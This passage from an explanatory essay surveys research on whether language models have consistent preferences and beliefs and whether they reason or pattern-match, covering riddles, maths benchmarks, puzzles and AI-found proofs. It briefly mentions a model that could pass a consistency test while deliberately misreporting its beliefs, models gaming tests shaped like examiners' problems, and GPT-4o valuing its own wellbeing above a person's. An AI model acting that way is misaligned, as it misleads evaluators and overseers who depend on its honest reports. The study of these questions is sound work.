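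These results are compatible with the low rate of circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. Both suggest that models' preferences mostly follow a consistent order, with scattered reversals. But the two sets of results conflict on whether larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning on, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model, in one case from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered that of GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

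Perhaps a model has no preferences of its own and acts out many characters, each with coherent preferences. Andrews thinks examiners should assign a model one role for each batch of questions, since two characters needn't agree. In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) tested for a mixture of characters using choices that GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash made from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. They checked whether each model's choices could have come from a population of agents, each with a fixed ranking of the watches. In such a population, adding a watch to a menu can't make more agents choose one that was already there. Neither model's choices fitted any such population, although DeepSeek's came closer. With 8,807 menus, the test could detect small departures, so failing it doesn't mean the choices were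 chaotic. But the results are evidence against a mixture of consistent characters, unless the menu affects which character the model adopts.

### Choices under uncertainty

When outcomes are uncertain, a rational choice depends on how likely they are as well as how good they are. In the standard theory, a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An agent's preferences fit this theory if they meet four axioms:

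- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on these axioms. Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, and those that answered at once often failed basic requirements. Reasoning models also strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This preference, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can conflict with expected utility. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin than on drawing a red ball from an unknown mix of red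 and black, and would also rather bet on the coin than on drawing a black ball. No probability of red explains both choices. Andrews points out that some people would want an AI system to be cautious in this way, so whether this preference counts as a failure depends on which axioms one accepts.

Models can also be inconsistent between choosing options and pricing them. The forum post *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a business with two sales leads. Lead A has an 80% chance of a $300 job and lead B has a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, so they are worth $240 and $280 on average. A cautious agent might reasonably prefer A. But the post, which covers 25,920 queries to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports a pattern of models choosing the safer option and then putting a higher price on the riskier one. Someone could exploit such a model by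 selling it B at the price it gave, letting it swap B for A, and then buying A back at the lower price it gave for A.

An agent's choices alone often don't show whether its beliefs or its goals explain them. A medical model that doesn't recommend treatment may think the illness is unlikely, or it may give great weight to the treatment's downsides. As *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes, the same choice can fit different preferences under different assumed probabilities. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test that examines beliefs and preferences together. The agent spends a budget on tickets that pay out in different circumstances. Its choices pass if and only if they all fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function for money that doesn't favor risk.

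Suppose one ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays £1 if it stays dry. In round 1, an agent has 100 points, and rain tickets cost 0.6 points each and dry tickets 0.4. It buys 110 rain tickets and 85 dry ones. Buying more of the more expensive ticket makes sense only if the agent thinks rain is at least one and a half times as likely as dry weather, a chance of at least 60%. In round 2, it has 200 points and the prices swap. It buys 170 rain tickets and 220 dry ones, which makes sense only if it thinks the chance of dry weather is at least 60%, so no single forecast fits both rounds.

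GARP would not detect this conflict. The second set of tickets would have cost 190 points in round 1, so the agent could not have afforded it then, and a utility function that ignores probabilities can fit both purchases. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that applied Echenique and Saito's test to a language model.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model's choices are consistent with its beliefs. The researchers described patients to a model and asked for the probability that each had a certain condition, such as structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to diagnose the same patient or decline to. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, its diagnosis shouldn't give any further information about who is ill. For example, among patients to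 whom it gives a 30% chance, those it diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest.

Yamin and colleagues tested four model set-ups on four sets of patients, and in all 16 combinations the models' diagnoses reflected information about illness that their stated probabilities left out. For Llama 4 Scout, knowing the diagnosis as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 the reduction was only about 5% to 6%, and some of those estimates were compatible with no reduction. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the models' choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose, or at least did not clearly move the wrong way.

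A model can fail this test even if its diagnosis was reasonable. For example, it would fail if it rounded 26% and 34% to 30% when stating them but used the exact figures when diagnosing. Passing also wouldn't show that the model believed what it said. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated system could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. They also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent with one another, and models that did well on one test did not necessarily do well on the other.

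### What passing and failing show

If the test has enough power, a model that passes is very unlikely to have chosen at random. Its answers match those that some rational agent would give, which is a kind of output rationality, but the answers of a look-up table or a rule for splitting points can match them too. Passing would be even weaker evidence if developers adopted another of Andrews's proposals, penalising models for violations during training, because a model might then learn to be consistent on the kinds of problems that examiners tend to set.

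Consistent beliefs can be false. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models decided whether to accept contracts that earned them money if they succeeded and lost them money if they failed. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances. But a model that wrongly thinks it has a 90% chance of success can keep accepting contracts that lose money while its choices remain consistent with its beliefs. Finding the mistake requires comparing its estimate with how often it succeeds.

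A system's goals can be consistent and still be bad. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues inferred that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Making those preferences fully consistent would not make them better. Measuring consistency also reveals little about how easily someone can change a system's goals. When Tak and colleagues prompted models to act with mild fear, the models never chose to gamble, yet such prompts lowered their scores on the axioms only modestly.

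Failing such a test is evidence that a system doesn't have one settled set of beliefs and preferences that guides all its answers. It is much weaker evidence that the system doesn't respond to reasons at all. People violate GARP too, and Chen and colleagues' human subjects were on average less consistent than GPT-3.5 on the original questions. A violation also shows only that the answers conflict, not which of them is at fault. To find that out, an examiner has to change the question and see which answers change, as Chen and colleagues did when they reworded the prices.

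## Experiments that alter familiar problems

Psychologists learned this lesson from a horse called Clever Hans. In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic and tapped out his answers with a hoof. Hans was often right even when a stranger asked the question and von Osten was away. A committee of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans nearly always failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. Pfungst worked out that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

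Clever Hans would usually tap the same number of times whether he was counting or watching the questioner, so Pfungst had to remove the cue without making the sum harder. Melanie Mitchell discusses the horse as a cautionary tale in her interview with Quanta Magazine.

### Four ways to get a familiar problem right

A test for pattern-matching has to specify what kind of pattern the model might be using, because different kinds survive different changes to a problem. Suppose Anna buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 4, and the question is how many whole eggs she has. A system could arrive at 32 in at least four ways:

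- Stored answer: it recognises the problem and repeats "32".
- Surface cue: it sees the word "breaks" and subtracts, without considering what happened to the eggs.
- Template with slots: it has learned to multiply the first two numbers in problems of this shape and subtract the third, and it can put new numbers in the slots.
- General procedure: it works out what each statement implies about the number of whole eggs, and can do the same for stories unlike any it has met.

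An examiner can change the numbers, reword the story, or add that 5 of the eggs are brown. Changing a premise is more drastic. If the shop replaces every broken egg, the answer becomes 36. The examiner can also lengthen the problem by sending Anna to the shop 20 times.

| How the system answers | New numbers | New wording | Irrelevant sentence | Changed premise | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
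| Stored answer | Fails | Right if it still recognises the problem | Right if it still recognises the problem | Fails | Fails |
| Surface cue | Right while the cue fits | Right while the cue fits | Right while the cue fits | Fails if the cue stays and the answer changes | Right while the cue fits |
| Template with slots | Right | Right if it still finds the slots | Fails if the extra number lands in a slot | Fails | Fails beyond the template's size |
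| General procedure | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right, apart from slips |

A system that recites a stored "32" can still answer correctly when the sentence about brown eggs is added, because the right answer is still 32. Adding an irrelevant sentence is therefore a good test for templates but a poor one for stored answers, while changing the numbers is a good test for stored answers but a poor one for templates. The four ways are also not sharply separate, since a template with enough optional slots is close to a general procedure, and a system may use different ways for different problems.

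### Psychology tests given to language models

Many researchers have tested models with questions that psychologists wrote for people. The best known, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

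In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Few people get this right, but many more do when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over a certain age and the cards show drinks and ages, although the logic is the same.

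*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected tests like these from six fields, including cognitive science, economics and game theory, and gave them to models such as GPT-4o and Llama 2. The models were fairly rational overall, larger ones did better, and models did better on concrete scenarios than on abstract ones. Zhou and colleagues take the last result as a sign that models can understand real situations, but it could equally be because people write far more about drinks and ages than about vowels and even numbers. Some of the tests are questionnaires that ask respondents how much they reflect on their own thoughts, and what a model writes about itself may have little to do with how it solves problems.

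A model can pass a famous test without understanding the principle being tested. Many textbooks and websites explain the Linda problem, so a model can answer "bank teller" from memory, or because it has learned that the longer description is a trap. An examiner can check for this by changing "and" to "or" and asking whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or to be a bank teller *or* active in the feminist movement. The longer description is now more probable, so a model that has only learned to avoid it will answer incorrectly.

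### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made this kind of change to 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, and the solution is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the story makes sense literally. They gave nine models both versions of every riddle ten times, and asked 100 people at Princeton University six questions each. They also recorded whether each answer relied on a trick or took the question literally.

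| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Trick answers to genuine riddles | Trick answers to altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models' rate of trick answers fell by 33 percentage points between the two versions. The rate would have stayed the same if the models had responded only to a question's resemblance to a riddle, so its content had some effect on their answers. The effect was larger in people, whose rate fell by 52 points.

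The models get altered riddles wrong partly because they retrieve stored answers. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word, and the models reproduced some riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to get the altered version wrong. This is strong evidence of retrieval, because familiarity with a riddle should not make it harder to answer a different question that has an ordinary answer.

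Fascendini and colleagues argue that even if it is statistically sensible to expect a trick, the models failed to check whether this question needed one. One could defend the models on the grounds that "How is that possible?" suggests there is something to explain, and that almost everything that looks like a riddle is one. The criticism is still fair, especially since people faced the same misleading phrasing and were mostly not misled by it.

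But the people had unlimited time and a sheet of paper, while the researchers ran the models without their reasoning modes and asked for a one-sentence explanation. The results also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 91% of all the questions and had the smallest drop from genuine to altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest. Most of the models therefore showed a weakness under these conditions, but Gemini largely did not.

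### School problems with new numbers

The best-known study of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), used GSM8K, a benchmark of over 8,000 school problems much like the one about eggs. It turned 100 of the problems into templates, filled each with new names and numbers in 50 different ways, and compared how 25 models did on the originals and the variants.

Most models scored somewhat lower on the variants, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had been in the models' training data, and that the models were copying steps from that data rather than reasoning logically. But some models' scores barely fell, including GPT-4o's.

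GSM-Symbolic also treats the variation in scores among its 50 versions of the test as a sign of fragility. Scores on the best and worst versions differed by over 12 percentage points for one small model, Gemma 2 9B, and by about 15 for another, Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone can explain gaps of this size. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 versions will beat the worst by about 18 points on average. The models do fail some problems that they solve with other numbers, but so would a solver who used a sound method and made frequent slips.

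Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. Only 8 showed a significant change. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' report. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder even for a solver with a general procedure. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases.

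They then tried four other ways of asking the questions, two of which let the model write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant under any of the four. This undermines the claim that all the models shared a single failure of reasoning. Those five may still have had stored answers, because each model was tested on only 100 original problems, and a test that small can easily miss a real drop of a few points.

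Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models and did not re-examine the most striking part of the 2024 study, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as a fixed template would if the extra number were inserted into it. The added sentences lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and by a large amount for the early reasoning model o1-preview.

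Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed two of the models eight solved problems in which the correct solution ignored an extra remark of this sort. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and one of the Phi-3 models did slightly worse. The models might have assumed that the small kiwis didn't count because school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, but the examples had made clear that such remarks should be ignored. Reliance on a template is therefore the more convincing explanation for these two small models' errors.

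More recent evidence suggests that the effect of rewording depends largely on how familiar the original test is. *GSM-SEM* (2026) used software to reword problems more thoroughly while keeping the answers the same. All 14 models tested did worse on the reworded versions of GSM8K and related tests. Accuracy also fell by about 5% on a set of problems published in 2022, but it did not fall on a set published in November 2025, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. If rewording had simply made problems harder to follow, scores on the new set should have fallen too. It is more likely that the models' scores on the older tests were partly due to memory.

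### Puzzles that get longer

A general procedure for a small puzzle should also work on a large one. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

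The Apple researchers ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle. The reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small and medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to almost zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

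Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment that he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments and made three main points:

1. Long solutions run into limits on output, and models sometimes stop early on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
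2. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing at the impossible.
3. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded.

The second point is correct, but it doesn't explain the results on small puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The first point explains less than it seems to, because by Lawsen's own estimate the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, and the accuracy of most had collapsed before nine. They may have stopped early even though they could have continued. If so, they still failed the task, but the failure is poor evidence that they lacked the ability to continue.

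The third point is weaker than it looks, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have written from memory. Lawsen also ran only a few trials. Still, his result shows why giving the models the algorithm made no difference. If they could already produce it but had trouble carrying it out, supplying it would not help.

A model that solves small puzzles but fails on large ones may still have a general procedure, because even rare slips add up over many moves. A solver who knows exactly what to do but gets one move in 1,000 wrong will complete the Tower of Hanoi 97% of the time with five disks, 36% of the time with ten, and almost never with 15.

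Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked out how accuracy should fall if small errors build up inside a model until they push it to a wrong token. The transformer of the title is the type of neural network behind most language models. They assume that the total error is random, that its typical size grows in proportion to the length c of the task, and that the model goes wrong when the error passes a threshold. In the simplest version, where the error can point in two independent directions, their formula reduces to

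accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where r measures how noisy the model is. Suppose r is 0.0001. The second column below gives the resulting accuracy, and the third shows what would happen if each step instead had the same independent chance of going wrong, with that chance set so that the two columns agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Errors build up | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | almost 100% | 87% |
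| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 300 | 11% | 25% |

When errors build up, the model looks flawless for a while and then fails quickly, much as it would if the problems had become too hard for it to understand. Raju and Netrapalli compared the full formula with the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using some 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in many cases, but accuracy deviated from it systematically in some, and it failed completely in one. Even a good fit doesn't prove that noise is the cause, since the formula has two adjustable numbers and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. But the good fits do show that a sudden collapse doesn't prove the model lacks a procedure for solving the problem.

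Noise doesn't easily explain all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong by about the fifth move of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. Another possible explanation is that a simple rule gives every next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires some search. A newly invented puzzle that follows a simple rule could separate these explanations, because only the first predicts that models would fail it early.

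Newer models still struggle with long tasks when they have to do all the work in text. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on randomly generated formulas, which the models could not have memorised. Each formula is a series of terms that each depend on 3 of 12 switches. The model is given the terms found so far, along with 32 worked examples, and has to name the three switches in the next term, which a random guess would get right once in 220 times. It must first cancel out the effect of all the known terms, so the task gets longer as more terms are known, but the method stays the same.

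| Terms already known | Sol 5.6, text only | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, text only | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues also tested, with two smaller models, whether the benefit came from writing a program or from running it. They left a program visible to the model after it had worked on one step, then asked for the next step without letting the model run any code. Accuracy fell to almost nothing, so those models could not carry out the right procedure by themselves even when it was in front of them.

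The software that runs the code helps the model only by executing the program it receives. The model has to supply the method for finding the next term, and that method has to work for 255 terms as well as for 15. The model is also much less likely to have copied the method from a textbook in this task than in the Tower of Hanoi. The results with code are therefore good evidence that these models can produce a general procedure, although the results without code show that they can't reliably carry out a long one in text.

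### What an error shows

Linguists and psychologists call that gap the difference between competence and performance. Someone who knows the rules of multiplication may still get a ten-digit product wrong in their head. In "Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons" (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers readily allow for this gap in people but often forget to do so for machines. The conditions of a test may cause a machine's errors or make its answers differ from a person's.

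Firestone's examples come mostly from vision. Some images look like coloured static to people, while a machine confidently labels them as particular objects. This difference may not show that the machine sees nothing like what we see, because the machine has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people are usually free to say "static". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone also gave people labels to choose from, they picked the machine's label more often than chance. Firestone recommends putting machines under human limits, putting people under the machine's limits, or, where neither is possible, giving each a version of the task that suits it.

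By this standard, several of the comparisons with people are unfair. In the riddle experiment, people had time to think, while the models' reasoning modes were off. Apple did not test people on writing out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and few would manage it. GPT-3.5's trouble with reworded prices is better evidence, because people saw the reworded prices too and their consistency fell much less.

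Blaming a failure on a lapse in performance can also become an excuse, so anyone who does so has to name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the failure disappears. Koplow and colleagues did this by letting models run code. Nobody has done the same for River Crossing with three pairs, where the solution is too short for slips or output limits to be likely causes of failure.

### When people fail the same tests

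In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the task is to say where Chicago is now. It is still north, because turning around changes only the direction Ali faces. People were right 71% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, even though the models were instructed to reply with only a word or phrase.

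People's errors depended on details that should not have mattered. People did better when the thing to Ali's north was a city than when it was a painting. The same questions tended to be hard for the models. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because when Studdiford and Lupyan later repeated questions to a second group, people who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely than others to get it wrong the second time. The researchers also traced the human-like errors of several models to parts of their networks that respond to a problem's subject matter. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern-matching in everyday reasoning.

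One of their examples suggests a different interpretation. If coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of people correctly say that the coffee gets colder. If stew is on the table instead, fewer than 1% say that it gets colder. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so almost everyone must have had a reason to answer "warmer". People usually heat stew on a stove, so they may have assumed that the writer mentioned the stove because Ali was about to heat the stew. That would be a poor reading of the question but a sensible use of background knowledge. It can't explain the mistakes about north and south, where no knowledge of paintings makes the wrong answer reasonable.

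A model that makes these errors may still be reasoning, but the errors don't show that it is, because a system that only matched patterns would make them too. If such a system is just as likely to make them as one that reasons, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the errors aren't evidence either way. Some defenders of AI nevertheless argue that since people make these errors and people reason, models that make them reason too. If resembling people in this way were a sign of reasoning, the most accurate models would show the least of it, because they made fewer of the human errors and resembled people less. A simpler explanation of the resemblance is that models learn from text that people wrote.

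The opposite argument is that people often don't reason either, since they fail by matching patterns just as models do. That may well be true of quick answers to everyday questions, but it isn't true of everything people do. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that someone who thinks the painting has moved to the south can step back and see the error. A person can match patterns on one occasion and reason on the next, and the same could be true of a model.

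Both arguments judge reasoning by comparison with people, which process rationality doesn't require. A person or model that says Chicago is now to the south has failed to respond to the fact that decides the question. Finding out whether they can respond to it requires giving them more time, asking them to check, or drawing their attention to the city's position.

### Whether models now pass

Mitchell thinks researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She described AI to Quanta Magazine as a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and proposed adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain what they understand. If she is right, a good score on a test designed for people means less when a machine gets it. We trust a driving test because people who can park and turn can usually handle a road they haven't seen,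 but we don't know which of a machine's abilities occur together.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) go further in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, arguing that models produce text from learned associations, and that their explanations resemble human inference only because the training text contains so much of it. In their view, a model told to think step by step is imitating how people set out solutions, not making deductions. To test this with altered problems, researchers would first have to specify which changes would prevent learned associations from producing the right answer.

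Lawsen, by contrast, holds that the real question is "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". Kelly and colleagues also judged the leading models favourably in *Humanity's First Exam*. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine, describes his whiplash at seeing Apple's critique followed by gold medals for reasoning models at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The optimists are right that models have largely overcome several of the older failures. Changing the numbers in a problem barely affected GPT-4o's performance in 2024, rewording did not lower performance on a recent set of problems, and models that can run code can handle long calculations. The optimists' case is weaker for problems whose premises have been changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on riddles altered to remove the trick, but most of the models given the same test in 2026 did not, and nobody has published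 results for those models with their reasoning modes on.

Passing the same tests will also be weaker evidence in future, because the 30 altered riddles are now online with their answers and a later model could have memorised them. The software behind *GSM-SEM* addresses this by generating new rewordings each time it runs. But it keeps the original answers, so a model that recognises a reworded problem can still give the memorised answer.

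## New discoveries and long practical work

The main weakness of published tests is that a model may have memorised the answers. Open problems avoid this because they have no known solution to memorise, and in 2026 AI systems solved some famous ones. Practical work in shops and software companies is harder to score, but it can last for weeks, so it gives evidence about whether a system keeps pursuing a goal when things go wrong.

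### Points one unit apart

In May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning model solved a problem from 1946 "in one shot", according to Quanta Magazine. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. Among the simple attempts that OpenAI (2026) describes, a row of points gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because nearly every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

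Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. On a grid of whole numbers, a point has 12 others at distance 5. Four lie straight along its row and column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, all these distances become 1, and a large grid has about 6n pairs. Some longer distances have even more partners, but only a bigger grid has room for them. With the best distance for each n, the number of pairs grows like

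n^(1 + C / log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

The model proved him wrong by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

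Its main idea was to replace the grid. Mathematicians can treat Erdős's grid points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For example, 3 + 4i is the point 3 steps across and 4 steps up. The model instead used more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. It then used tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew those tools well but had not expected them to apply to points on a plane.

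Neither a stored answer nor a habit of repeating what most people have written can explain this. The prevailing view was that Erdős was right, and mathematicians had found some support for it by proving similar statements about other ways of measuring distance. A model that repeated the views in the literature would have tried to prove the conjecture instead of refuting it.

Whether a result is new still matters. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI had faced criticism for overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems. In that case, in October 2025, GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. This time, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The model solved this problem "in one shot", but OpenAI had run it on a collection of Erdős problems, and success rates on such lists have been only a few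 per cent.

### Three proofs from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and gives the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to any given size. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language.

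A valid Lean proof can prove something other than what its author meant if the author translated the theorem into Lean wrongly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out such a mistranslation in Alpöge's code. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

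The choice of problem also eases the worry about selective reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, and had named it more often than any other.

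Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of calculation. A square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. For larger tables, both combine one product for every way of choosing a number from each row without using any column twice, but the determinant subtracts half of the products and the permanent adds them all. A 20 × 20 table has more than two quintillion such products. A shortcut finds its determinant in a few thousand steps, and the new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the exact result from Anthropic's paper, which is that any method using only addition and multiplication needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) steps for an n × n table. This eventually exceeds every fixed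 power of n.

According to Zhang (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the two proofs appeared about four hours apart and differ at some key steps. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, found the proofs' techniques similar, so they may have a common source, as may the two solutions of Erdős conjecture 397.

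On the same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. "Linear time" means the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers already had a linear method that relied on random choices, and a very nearly linear one that didn't. Finding a linear method without random choices had been an open problem for decades. Khanna and his co-authors write that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified and simplified its work.

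### Search and reasoning

Quanta Magazine defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow logically from one another. Every valid proof has that form, so these systems have certainly produced reasoning in the sense of a text that a reasoner could have written. But a valid proof does not show how the system found it. Because a checker rejects every invalid proof, a system could make a vast number of poorly chosen attempts, publish only those that passed, and never publish a mistake.

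Blind trial and error can't fully explain how an AI system finds a long proof. If a proof needs 100 steps and each step has ten possible moves, there are 10^100 possible sequences. A computer that had checked a trillion sequences every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^29 of them.

A search without reasoning can still achieve a lot if it keeps its partial successes. Natural selection produced eyes and wings this way. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins illustrated the process with a program that started from 28 random characters and aimed for a line from *Hamlet*. There are about 10^40 possible strings of that length, far too many to find the line by random guessing. The program made copies with random errors, kept the copy closest to the target, and repeated this, reaching the line in 43 rounds. Evolution has no target sentence, but it also keeps what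 works. A proof checker allows something similar because it can confirm small results on the way to a large one. When Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, it proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

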